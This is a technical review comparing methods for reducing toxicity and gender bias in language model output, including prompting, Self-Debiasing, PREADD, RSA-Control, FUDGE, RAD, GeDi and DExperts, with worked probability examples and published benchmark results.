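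The same experiment included five methods that steer a model by altering its internal activations. The best succeeded in 48% of cases, even with 200 labelled examples to find the steering direction and another 100 to tune its strength, whereas the instruction needed no examples.

Guardieiro and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction by adding a constant to the attention scores of its tokens, so that the model attends to it more. Changing the constant adjusts the strength of control, which plain prompting doesn't allow, but the method requires access to the model's internals. It helped on several other tasks, such as expressing a given emotion, but on toxicity it succeeded in 62% of cases, no better than the instruction alone.

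This result comes from one model, one wording and 100 prompts. It isn't a controlled comparison with GPT-2, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is about ten times the size of GPT2-large and the two studies selected their prompts differently. But the instruction greatly reduced toxicity in Llama and increased it in GPT-2, and instruction tuning is the most obvious reason. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test prompt-contrast decoding, so their results don't show whether it would have reduced toxicity more than the instruction did.

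### Negation in tuned models

The instruction that worked on Llama contained the word "non-toxic", so a negated term doesn't necessarily make an instruction fail, though it can. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, and told it not to use that word. Words with a probability below 0.2 before the ban still appeared in 5% of answers, and words at 0.8 or above appeared in 44%.

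Even when the ban failed, it usually made the word less likely. Among words with a probability of 0.8 or above before the ban, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 where the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban, and by 0.19 where it didn't. The ban made the word *more* likely in 27% of all failures, but also in 13% of successes. So the ban sometimes backfires, but most failures happen because it is too weak.

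Other researchers disagree about how general the backfiring is. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found a consistent rebound straight after an instruction not to mention something, and a stronger one after long or related distracting text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that the forbidden concept was still detectable in models' internal states, but generally less so than when the prompt mentioned it without forbidding it.

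Avoiding toxicity should be easier than Rana's task, because an unfinished sentence has many polite continuations, while each of his questions had one natural answer. But if the same trend holds, an instruction will fail most often where an insult is the most likely next word, as it is in many of the challenging prompts.

### When plain prompting is a strong baseline

On a base model, plain prompting is a weak baseline and can be worse than doing nothing. With GPT2-large, 51.9% of continuations are toxic when the model is uncontrolled and 58.4% are toxic under the polite prompt, so a method with no effect would still show an 11% reduction relative to prompting. A gain over plain prompting on such a model therefore means little unless the uncontrolled model's figure is also reported.

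Results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that a single sentence asking for non-toxic text is a strong baseline on an instruction-tuned model. A single sentence asking for fairness is a weak one, because it barely changes the gender scores. This may be partly because a model can avoid an insult within one sentence, whereas gender bias is often a pattern across many answers that each seem unbiased on their own. For gender, a procedure such as placeholders or guided revision is a stronger prompting baseline.

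The wording of the prompt also matters. Researchers often try several control strengths for their own method, so a fair comparison would try several wordings of the prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tried eleven, while Wang and Demberg reported only one.

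## Comparing two prompts at every word

GPT-2 writes ruder text when the prompt promises politeness, but it may still have learned what rude text looks like. Prompt-contrast decoding uses that knowledge to adjust the ordinary next-word distribution by comparing it with the distribution after a line that invites harmful text. The program picks a word from the adjusted distribution, adds it to the text both with and without the harmful line, and repeats. It never picks a word from the distribution produced with that line.

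The two best-known methods of this kind, Self-Debiasing (Schick and colleagues) and PREADD (Pei and colleagues), differ in how they turn the comparison into a penalty.

### Can a model recognise the harm?

Schick and colleagues began by testing whether models can recognise harmful text, an ability they call *self-diagnosis*. They showed a model a text, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of the answers:

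$$\text{self-diagnosis score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The test set for each of six kinds of harm consisted of the 10,000 GPT-2 texts that Perspective rated most likely to contain it and the 10,000 it rated least likely. GPT2-small did no better than chance on any of the six. GPT2-XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, averaged 87.3%. Texts from the middle of Perspective's range would have been harder to classify. Deleting the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely reduced almost every model's accuracy.

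Prompt-contrast decoding, though, only needs harmful text to be more likely after a harmful line than after a harmless one, so the model doesn't have to answer a question. Wang and Demberg tested this on 2,000 continuations for each kind of harm, half with the highest Perspective scores and half with the lowest. They classed a continuation as harmful if the model gave it a higher probability after a description of the harm than after a description of the opposite. GPT2-small was right 75.65% of the time on average, slightly more often than the larger versions. So a model that can't answer the question may still work for prompt-contrast decoding.

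A model that recognises harm could instead write several complete continuations and discard the harmful ones. Schick and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if nearly all of them are harmful. Wang and Demberg tested this approach on 100 prompts and found that choosing from as many as 200 continuations worked considerably less well than steering each word.

### Self-Debiasing

Suppose the only words a model can write after "My neighbour is a" are an insult, "lawyer" and "friend". Their ordinary probabilities, *p*, are .30, .30 and .40. When the same opening follows a harmful line, their probabilities, *q*, are .60, .20 and .20.

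In Self-Debiasing, the harmful line reads "The following text contains", followed by a short description such as "a threat". Each word then gets a new weight:

$$\text{new weight} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } q \le p \\ p \times e^{\lambda (p - q)} & \text{if } q > p \end{cases}$$

The control strength λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. For the insult, *p* − *q* is −.30, so at λ = 10 its weight is multiplied by $e^{-3}$, or about .05, and falls from .30 to .015. "Lawyer" and "friend" became less likely after the harmful line, so they keep their weights of .30 and .40. Dividing by the total of .715 gives final probabilities of about .02, .42 and .56.

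Schick and colleagues considered removing every word with *q* above *p*, but they wanted to measure perplexity, which becomes infinite if a single correct word has zero probability. Even with the gradual penalty, some multipliers were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the researchers set a minimum multiplier of .01. In the example, the insult's multiplier reaches this minimum well before λ = 50, so the word's probability is about .004 at both λ = 50 and λ = 100, the two stronger settings they tested.

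The method can also handle several harms at once. The program computes *p* − *q* for each harmful line and uses the most negative result, so a word is penalised if even one line makes it more likely. Suppose a second line, about threats, gives the three words probabilities of .25, .45 and .30. "Lawyer" has risen from .30 to .45, perhaps because mentioning a lawyer can be a threat. Its weight is now multiplied by $e^{-1.5}$, and the final probabilities are .03, .14 and .83. "Lawyer" is a harmless word, but one of the two lines has cut its probability by more than half. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their method is often too aggressive with harmless words, and each extra line can cause more of them to be penalised.

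### PREADD

PREADD, short for Prefix-Adaptive Decoding, compares the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\text{new logit} = \log p + \alpha(\log q - \log p)$$

In terms of probabilities, each word's weight is $q^{\alpha} p^{1-\alpha}$. At α = 0 the model is uncontrolled. At α = 1 the two log *p* terms cancel and leave *q*, which is plain prompting with the added line. Values above 1 exaggerate the line's effect, and negative values reverse it. The same two distributions therefore give a whole range of results:

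| α | Insult | "lawyer" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .84 | .09 | .07 |
| 1 (plain prompting with the harmful line) | .60 | .20 | .20 |
| 0 (no control) | .30 | .30 | .40 |
| −1 | .11 | .32 | .57 |
| −1.5 | .06 | .31 | .63 |

At α = −1, each weight is $p^2/q$. That gives .15 for the insult, .45 for "lawyer" and .80 for "friend", a total of 1.40.

Pei and colleagues used α = −1 for both toxicity and gender bias. To make film reviews more positive or negative, they used α = 2 with an added line describing the sentiment they wanted. They report that text tends to become incoherent when α is above about 2.5 or below about −2.5.

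The ratio *q*/*p* works like a classifier that needs no training. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the probability that the harmful line came before the text, given that this word came next. A ratio of 2 for the insult means that seeing it doubles that probability. At α = −1, PREADD divides the word's ordinary probability by this ratio.

The added line, or prefix, comes in two forms. The fixed version, PREADD-S, uses one sentence that the researchers wrote for each task. The gender sentence is "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", and the toxicity sentence describes the text as stereotyped, threatening, sexually explicit or profane. The retrieved version, PREADD-D, searches the bank of 1,000 toxic sentences for the one most similar to the user's prompt. To measure similarity, a small model converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The retrieved sentence is itself toxic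 text rather than a description of the harm, and the method relies on the language model's tendency to continue with similar text.

In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) use the same formula with γ in place of α. They adapted the technique from image generation and mainly use strengths above 1 to make a model follow its prompt more closely.

PREADD can also raise the probability of very unlikely words. If a word has an ordinary probability of .0001 and a probability of .000001 after the harmful line, α = −1 multiplies its weight by 100, whether or not the word makes sense. Pei and colleagues suggest removing implausible words first, with top-k or nucleus sampling. Contrastive decoding, a 2022 method, has a similar safeguard. It subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, but considers only words to which the large model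 gives a high enough probability. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added such a threshold to classifier-free guidance.

### Converting between units of strength

Dekoninck and colleagues write PREADD as a subtraction, *M* − λ*M*<sub>toxic</sub>, where *M* is the ordinary log-probabilities and *M*<sub>toxic</sub> is the log-probabilities after the harmful line. Their λ is unrelated to the λ in Self-Debiasing, and it isn't PREADD's α with the sign reversed.

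The formula comes from looking for a distribution that is close to the ordinary one and far from the harmful one. The solution divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights, here 1 − λ, before applying the softmax. Without this division, the control would change the distribution even if the harmful line had no effect. For example, if *q* equals *p* and λ = 0.6, the subtraction would leave 0.4 log *p*, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 2.5.

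After the division, the expression can be rearranged into PREADD's form:

$$\frac{\log p - \lambda \log q}{1 - \lambda} = \log p - \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda}(\log q - \log p)$$

Comparing this with PREADD's own formula gives

$$\alpha = -\frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

| λ | Equivalent α |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 |
| 0.96 | −24 |
| 0.99 | −99 |

Dekoninck and colleagues ran PREADD on GPT-2 at λ = 0.5, which is equivalent to the α = −1 that Pei and colleagues chose. On their three larger models they used λ = 0.6, which makes the control one and a half times as strong. λ has to stay below 1, and the strength rises steeply as it gets close, so going from 0.96 to 0.99 makes the control about four times as strong.

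Classifier-free guidance can also use a "negative prompt". This version starts from the harmful distribution and moves towards the ordinary one and past it. Its γ equals 1 − α, so PREADD's α = −1 corresponds to γ = 2.

### The union operator

PREADD changes the probability of every word for which *p* and *q* differ, including harmless ones. Dekoninck and colleagues restrict the change to words that the harmful line makes more likely. Their *union* of two distributions takes the larger of the two log-probabilities for each word, and they subtract this union instead of *M*<sub>toxic</sub>:

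$$M - \lambda\,\text{union}(M_{\text{toxic}}, M)$$

If *q* is no larger than *p*, the union is log *p*. Subtracting λ log *p* and dividing by 1 − λ returns log *p*, so the word keeps its weight. If *q* is larger than *p*, the word gets the same penalty as in PREADD. At λ = 0.5, which is equivalent to α = −1, the insult's weight falls to .30²/.60 = .15, while "lawyer" and "friend" keep .30 and .40. The final probabilities are about .18, .35 and .47.

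The union operator therefore acts on the same words as Self-Debiasing but measures the change as PREADD does. Writing *s* for λ/(1 − λ), which is the same as −α, the three penalties are:

| Method | Amount subtracted from log *p* | Words affected |
|---|---|---|
| PREADD | *s*(log *q* − log *p*) | All (where *q* is below *p*, this is a boost) |
| Union | *s*(log *q* − log *p*) | Only those with *q* above *p* |
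| Self-Debiasing | λ(*q* − *p*) | Only those with *q* above *p* |

Here are the results for the example:

| Next word | *p* | *q* | PREADD, α = −1 | Union, λ = 0.5 | Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | .30 | .60 | .11 | .18 | .02 |
| "lawyer" | .30 | .20 | .32 | .35 | .42 |
| "friend" | .40 | .20 | .57 | .47 | .56 |
| "friend" ÷ "lawyer" | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

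The bottom row compares the probabilities of the two harmless words. "Friend" starts out 1.33 times as likely as "lawyer", and Self-Debiasing and the union operator preserve that ratio. PREADD raises it to 1.78 because the harmful line halved the probability of "friend" but cut that of "lawyer" by only a third. This change doesn't help avoid the insult, and it moves the text further from what the model would otherwise have written. It could still be useful if words that become much less likely after a harmful line tend to be especially kind.

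Because the union operator doesn't change the weight of harmless words, Dekoninck and colleagues could run it at λ = 0.96 and above. At 0.96, *s* is 24, and a word that is only 5% more likely after the harmful line loses about 69% of its weight. As λ approaches 1, the operator turns into the outright ban that Schick and colleagues rejected.

### Common words and rare words

The λ of Self-Debiasing has no fixed conversion to the other units, because it multiplies a difference between probabilities and the others multiply a difference between logarithms. If the probability of a rare insult rises from .001 to .01, PREADD at α = −1 and the union operator at λ = 0.5 both cut its weight by 90% before rescaling, while Self-Debiasing cuts it by only 9% at λ = 10 and 59% at λ = 100. For the common insult in the example, which rises from .30 to .60, PREADD and the union operator cut the weight by 50%,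 while Self-Debiasing at λ = 10 cuts it by 95%.

Self-Debiasing is therefore better suited to the beam search that Schick and colleagues used, which seldom picks rare words, than to pure sampling. With pure sampling, many individually unlikely offensive words could escape most of the penalty and together still appear fairly often.

All three methods are less effective when the text is already abusive. The text itself then makes further abuse likely, so adding the harmful line changes the probabilities little, and *p* and *q* are close together. If an insult has a probability of .90 and the harmful line raises it to .95, the insult ends up at about .85 with Self-Debiasing, .81 with PREADD and .90 with the union operator, at the same strengths as before. In an example from Schick and colleagues, the prompt broke off partway into a threat, and GPT2-XL continued with the same repeated death threat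 with or without Self-Debiasing at λ = 10.

The methods also score each word before generating the rest of the sentence, so "killer" might lose probability even if the next word would have been "whale". Beam search reduces this problem somewhat because it extends several partial texts at once.

### RSA-Control

RSA-Control, by Wang and Demberg, is based on Rational Speech Acts, a theory of conversation in which speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. In RSA-Control, the listener is a calculation that estimates how likely the text so far is to have the desired quality, such as politeness. The program favours words that raise this estimate.

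The program first runs a model under several descriptions. One, the target, describes the text as polite, and the others, the distractors, each describe a kind of harm. The listener starts with equal belief in every description. After each word *w*, it updates its belief *b* in a description *a* by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{P(w \mid a)\, b_{\text{old}}(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(w \mid a')\, b_{\text{old}}(a')}$$

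To choose the next word, the program works out what the belief in the target would be after each candidate, and multiplies the candidate's ordinary probability by that belief raised to the power α:

$$\text{new weight} = p \times b_{\text{new}}(\text{target})^{\alpha}$$

The example also assumes that the polite description leaves the ordinary probabilities unchanged. With a single harmful description and a starting belief of one half, the insult would reduce the belief in politeness to .30/(.30 + .60), or .33. "Lawyer" would raise it to .60 and "friend" to .67. At α = 10, the bottom of the range in the main toxicity experiments, the insult ends up with a probability of less than .001, "lawyer" with .21 and "friend" with .79. "Friend" is almost four times as likely as "lawyer", so RSA-Control also changes the balance between harmless words.

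Unlike the other methods, this one carries its estimate of whether the text is polite from one word to the next. If earlier words had already raised the listener's probability that the text was polite to 95%, one insult would lower it only to about 90%. The final probabilities would then be .17, .34 and .49, a much smaller change with the same α. The control therefore has a stronger effect once a text has begun to look harmful.

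Wang and Demberg also let α vary between a minimum α₀ and a maximum α₀ + α₁:

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \alpha_0 + \frac{r_c}{r_a}\,\alpha_1$$

To set the control strength α, the program tries the minimum strength on the five most likely next words and compares the result with no control. The ratio $r_c$ is the share of their ordinary probability that those words retain, and $r_a$ is the factor by which the listener's belief in the target increases. Suppose the words retain 80% of their probability and the belief rises by a factor of 1.6. With α₀ and α₁ both equal to 10, the strength is 10 + (0.8/1.6) × 10 = 15. The program adds little to the minimum strength if that minimum already raises the belief a lot or makes the words much less likely. In the published examples, α stays at its minimum for most words and rises at the start of clauses and at nouns and verbs that strongly affect the meaning.

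The theory allows further rounds of reasoning, in which the speaker anticipates a listener who anticipates the speaker. A second round at α = 5 gave results similar to a single round at α = 20, so Wang and Demberg used only one.

For the toxicity task, GPT2-small does the listener's calculations even when GPT2-XL generates the text. In that case, RSA-Control uses two models, like the auxiliary-model methods, but neither was trained on labelled examples of toxicity.

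### What the comparison costs

Comparing prompts is awkward even with an online service that returns the log-probabilities needed, because the program has to choose each word itself. Generating 32 tokens with two prompts would take 64 requests. Such services also usually return only the few most likely words, so a word's probability under one of the prompts may be missing. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), classifier-free guidance, which requires the same access, is not widely adopted for running large language models.

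Each prompt also needs its own pass through the model for every word. Two prompts almost double the computation, as Sanchez and colleagues note for classifier-free guidance. Self-Debiasing against six harms takes seven passes instead of one. RSA-Control also uses seven descriptions for toxicity, but it runs them on GPT2-small, which has 117 million parameters. If computation is proportional to model size, these seven passes add only about 55% to the computation of GPT2-XL.

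The passes can run in parallel, so the time may increase by a smaller percentage than the computation does. When Wang and Demberg used RSA-Control to adjust the reading level of summaries by Llama-2-7b-chat, the time per token rose by 18%, from 0.028 to 0.033 seconds, and memory use rose by 23%. The added prompts were short because they left out the article. Including it would have taken more time and memory, and it made the control less effective.

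Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the number of passes with *speculative sampling*. A model can check several given words in one pass, but normally has to write them one at a time. The program therefore drafts a few words from part of the formula, such as the ordinary prompt alone, and then runs the other prompt over all of them at once. It keeps each drafted word with a probability of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{probability under the full formula}}{\text{probability under the draft}}\right)$$

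If the method rejects a word, it discards the words that follow and draws a replacement from words to which the draft had given too little probability. The output has exactly the same distribution as it would without the shortcut.

Suppose the draft comes from the ordinary prompt and the full formula is PREADD at α = −1. The program always keeps "lawyer" and "friend", because both are more likely under the full formula. It keeps the insult with a probability of .107/.30, or 36%, and otherwise usually replaces it with "friend". Overall, it keeps 81% of the drafted words. At α = −1.5 it keeps only 76%, because stronger control makes the full formula's distribution less like the draft's.

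On Llama-2-13b-Chat, Dekoninck and colleagues measured the savings for formulas that combined the ordinary prompt with one or three others, such as a request for formal or happy answers:

| Formula | Passes per token, without → with speculation | Milliseconds per token, without → with speculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt alone | 1.00 → 0.80 | 24.9 → 22.8 |
| One added prompt (five tested) | 2.00 → 1.03–1.12 | 48–49 → 30–33 |
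| Three added prompts (two tested) | 4.00 → 1.32–1.44 | 97 → 43–46 |

Generation with the ordinary prompt alone also gets faster, because the program uses a simple autocomplete to draft some of the words. Compared with that faster version, adding one prompt still increases the time per token by 33% to 45%. The added prompts in this test also encouraged a style at moderate strength. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the number of passes rises with the control strength, so a strong push away from toxic text would probably save less time.

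## Steering with a trained second model

Prompt-contrast methods take their estimate of harm from the main model itself, while auxiliary models learn it from labelled examples. Most auxiliary-model methods start from Bayes' rule. For a next word *w* and a desired attribute *a*, such as being non-toxic,

$$P(w \mid a) \propto P(w)\,P(a \mid w)$$

where every probability also depends on the text so far. The main model already supplies *P*(*w*), so the second model only has to supply *P*(*a* | *w*), the probability that text containing this word has the attribute.

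The forerunner of these methods, PPLM, uses a classifier to adjust the main model's internal state (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models*). Before choosing each word, it calculates how the state would have to change for the classifier to detect less toxicity, then moves the state in that direction 3 to 10 times. The classifier is tiny, but the repeated adjustment is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token on GPT2-XL, compared with 0.06 seconds with no control. Later methods change only the next-word distribution.

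### FUDGE

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applies Bayes' rule almost directly. A classifier takes the text so far plus one candidate word and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. The program multiplies this estimate by the language model's probability for that word, then rescales the results across candidates so they sum to one.

In the earlier example, "My neighbour is a" could continue with an insult, "lawyer" or "friend", with probabilities of .30, .30 and .40. Suppose the classifier gives these continuations probabilities of .20, .80 and .90 of leading to a non-toxic text. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives .06, .24 and .36. Dividing these products by their sum, .66, gives final probabilities of .09, .36 and .55.

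The classifier learns to forecast by training on the beginnings of texts. A toxic comment of 20 tokens provides 20 training examples, one ending at each token, all labeled "toxic" even if the insult comes at the very end. In Yang and Klein's poetry experiment, forecasting helped the program complete a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, instead of writing "clear" immediately, it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

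Strictly, Bayes' rule requires the classifier to predict how the *main model* would finish the text. Yang and Klein met this requirement by training their poetry and topic classifiers on 10 million passages generated by GPT-2, the model they were steering. A toxicity classifier trained on people's comments predicts how people would finish the text, which may be different.

The formula has no parameter for adjusting control strength. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's raw output by a constant would add one, but they chose not to do this because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. They also scored only the 200 most likely words at each step.

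### RAD

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, also scores the most likely words one by one. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, add the score to the word's logit instead of multiplying the probability by it:

$$\text{new logit} = z + \beta\rho$$

Here *z* is the ordinary logit, ρ is a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher for less toxic text, and β is the control strength. Adding βρ to a logit multiplies the word's weight by $e^{\beta\rho}$, which gives RAD a much stronger effect than FUDGE. With scores of .20 for the insult and .90 for "friend", FUDGE shifts the odds between them by a factor of 4.5, while RAD shifts them by a factor of about 1,100 at β = 10, the weakest setting Deng and Raffel tested. The final probabilities with RAD would be less than .001 for the insult, .22 for "lawyer" and .78 for "friend".

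The reward model is GPT-2 Small, retrained on 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity. Like FUDGE's classifier, it is trained on every prefix of a text, but longer prefixes have more weight. It processes text only from left to right, so it can store its computations for the earlier text and then process only each candidate for the next word.

### GeDi

Scoring a whole vocabulary with a classifier would take tens of thousands of runs per word. Krause and colleagues avoid this by using a small language model as the classifier. They train it on labelled comments, each with a code at the start that marks it as toxic or clean. Running the model once with each code then gives the probability of every possible next word in a toxic comment and in a clean one. Bayes' rule converts these into a probability that the text is clean:

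$$P(\text{clean} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{clean})^{1/t}}{P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{clean})^{1/t} + P(x_{1:t} \mid \text{toxic})^{1/t}}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the *t* tokens of text up to and including the candidate. This version assumes that the two classes are equally common and omits a scaling factor that GeDi learns. To get the candidate's new weight, GeDi multiplies its ordinary probability by $P(\text{clean})^{\omega}$, where ω is the control strength.

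Suppose the candidate is the tenth token and the first nine fit both codes equally well. The insult is four times as likely under the toxic code, "lawyer" is equally likely under both, and "friend" is 1.5 times as likely under the clean code. The exponent 1/*t* spreads this evidence over ten tokens, so the probabilities of a clean text are nearly the same, at .47, .50 and .51. ω therefore has to be large. At the recommended setting of 30, the final probabilities are .03, .28 and .69. GeDi then discards some of the candidates with the lowest *P*(clean).

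Using two codes cancels whatever the toxic and clean training texts have in common. Krause and colleagues saw this when they trained models on positive and negative film reviews and prompted them with the openings of book chapters. Raters thought 55% to 65% of the results looked like film reviews when these models generated the text, compared with 2% to 16% when the models only guided GPT2-XL.

### DExperts

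Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, train two separate language models, an "expert" on clean comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. They add the difference between the two models' logits to the main model's:

$$\text{new logit} = z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)$$

In terms of probabilities, each word's weight is $p\,(p^+/p^-)^\alpha$. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of α = 2. With that strength and the ratios from the GeDi example, the weight of the insult falls to a sixteenth and that of "friend" rises by a factor of 2.25. The final probabilities are .02, .25 and .74.

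The difference can show that a word that is harmless by itself is dangerous in context. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the anti-expert makes "her" more likely than "his". DExperts also removes the main model's least likely words before making the adjustment, so it can't promote a nonsensical word as PREADD can.

### The same formulas with prompts

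DExperts and PREADD use the same arithmetic:

$$\text{PREADD:}\quad \log p + \alpha(\log q - \log p)$$
$$\text{DExperts:}\quad \log p + \alpha(\log p^+ - \log p^-)$$

DExperts and PREADD match exactly in form when DExperts uses the main model in place of the expert. The DExperts formula becomes $(1 + \alpha)\log p - \alpha \log p^-$, which is PREADD with the sign of α reversed and a model trained on toxic text instead of a harmful prompt. Liu and colleagues ran this version at a strength equivalent to PREADD's α = −2, twice the strength Pei and colleagues used. Prompts can also replace both the expert and the anti-expert. Dekoninck and colleagues list a 2022 method that adds the log-probabilities from one prompt and subtracts those from another.

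Like GeDi, RSA-Control estimates whether the text is harmless, but it uses written descriptions instead of trained codes. Only GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text.

| Adjustment to the ordinary distribution | Contrast from wording | Contrast from training |
|---|---|---|
| Add a difference between log-probabilities | PREADD | DExperts |
| Multiply by a power of the probability that the text is harmless | RSA-Control | GeDi |
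| Score each candidate with a classifier | – | FUDGE, RAD |

So if either DExperts or PREADD beats the other in an experiment, the reason has to be how well the two distributions separate harmful words from harmless ones, the control strength, or the sampling settings, rather than the basic formula.

### The original detoxification results

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on completing couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal, but not on toxicity. All of its toxicity scores therefore come from later comparisons with other methods. This is less of a worry than usual with PREADD, because Yang and Klein are two of its three authors.

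Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. With text designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts that each named one of three ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

Krause and colleagues used GeDi to guide GPT2-XL. The prompts were the openings of toxic comments, cut off before they became clearly toxic. People rated 100 outputs per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). With GeDi, the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17, or to 1.13 with a guide trained only to predict text. Ratings of linguistic quality didn't fall. These are large reductions, since the lowest possible score is 1, but the sample was small.

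Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and GPT-2 Large as the main model. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with Perspective:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | .520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
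| Clean expert writing alone | .485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | .363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | .352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | .302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | .314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Training a model on clean comments did little by itself. Most of the improvement came from subtracting the toxic model, but adding the clean one also reduced toxicity and improved fluency. The small experts, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, with 774 million.

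The comparison with GeDi is less clear. Liu and colleagues used the guide released by Krause and colleagues, which was trained on a different set of comments. They also kept GeDi's recommended penalty on repeated words, which may account for some of its high perplexity. So the result doesn't show that adding logits is better than applying Bayes' rule.

The difference in toxicity was smaller in human ratings than in Perspective scores. Raters compared single continuations and judged DExperts less toxic than uncontrolled GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This isn't surprising, because the prompts were harmless and the statistics in the table depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

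Deng and Raffel later tested RAD in the same way and rescored most of the older methods with the 2023 version of Perspective. Under the new scoring, expected maximum toxicity fell from .527 to .384 for uncontrolled GPT-2 Large and from .314 to .201 for DExperts. RAD reached .148 at β = 100 when choosing among 20 candidates, and its toxicity probability was 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for DExperts.

RAD also has a much lower reported perplexity than DExperts (13.7 against 32.4), but this gap overstates its advantage in fluency because the two figures have different baselines. Liu and colleagues, the source of the DExperts figure, measured 25.5 for the uncontrolled model, while Deng and Raffel's table lists 11.3. Relative to its own baseline, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and RAD by 21%. RAD's restriction to 20 candidates also lowers perplexity on its own.

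### What the second model requires

| Method | Labelled data for toxicity | What runs alongside the main model |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | 2 million rated comments | GPT-2 Small, once per candidate |
| GeDi | Equal numbers of toxic and clean comments | GPT-2 Medium, twice per token |
| DExperts | 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million clean comments | Two GPT-2 models, once each per token |
| PREADD, fixed prompt | None | The main model, a second time |

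These methods may work with much less data than they were trained on. Liu and colleagues retrained DExperts on only about 650 toxic comments, which took around three minutes on one graphics processor, and it still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Training on the full dataset took about 3 hours for the small experts and 16 for the large ones. To control a new attribute, these methods need new labels and another round of training, whereas a prompt-contrast method needs a new sentence.

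The second model also has to split text into the same tokens as the main model. DExperts adds logits token by token, so each token ID must stand for the same piece of text in all three models. GPT-3 and GPT-2 share a vocabulary, so DExperts could steer GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, even though the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens. This reduced GPT-3 Ada's expected maximum toxicity from .525 to .293.

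RAD can steer a model whose vocabulary differs from the reward model's by converting the tokens back into text, but it seems to lose accuracy. At β = 50, it cut expected maximum toxicity from .384 to .183 on GPT-2 Large, but only from .338 to .250 on LLaMA 7B. Deng and Raffel suspect that the vocabulary mismatch caused the smaller reduction, and suggest using a reward model from the same family as the main model. Saglam and Kalogerias give poor transfer between model families as one reason to avoid trained components, though they still used RAD as a baseline on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 in 2026. Comparing prompts avoids this problem because both distributions come from the same model.

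With a large main model, however, a small trained helper is cheaper to run than a second prompt. Deng and Raffel estimate the computation per token relative to no control:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD | 3.4× | 1.03× |

A two-prompt contrast takes about twice the compute in both cases. Two large experts also triple the number of parameters held in memory when the main model is GPT-2 Large, but add little to a model with 65 billion parameters. RAD also stores intermediate results for every candidate, so its memory use grows with the number of candidates.

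### When training is worth the trouble

The best argument for a trained model is that some attributes are easier to recognise than to describe. Dekoninck and colleagues steered GPT2-XL away from text that a detector classed as machine-written, a quality that no short prompt describes well. Poetic metre is another example. With Yang and Klein's classifiers, GPT-2 completed 44% of couplets with the right metre, rhyme and ending, while the uncontrolled model completed none. Toxicity is partly like this too, since labelled comments can convey judgments that a one-line definition leaves out.

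But a model trained on labels also learns the labellers' mistakes. The detoxification versions of GeDi, DExperts and RAD were all trained on comments from the public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective. Some of their success on Perspective may therefore come from learning what Perspective penalises, so the human ratings of GeDi and DExperts are especially useful. A prompt contrast has no such link to Perspective unless its prompts are selected by Perspective score, as in the retrieved version of PREADD.

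Pei and colleagues argue that prompt-based control needs no training data and may improve whenever the main model does, while a trained auxiliary model stays the same. The evidence for such improvement is mixed, since larger models did better in Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis test but not in Wang and Demberg's. Pei and colleagues also acknowledge that results can depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

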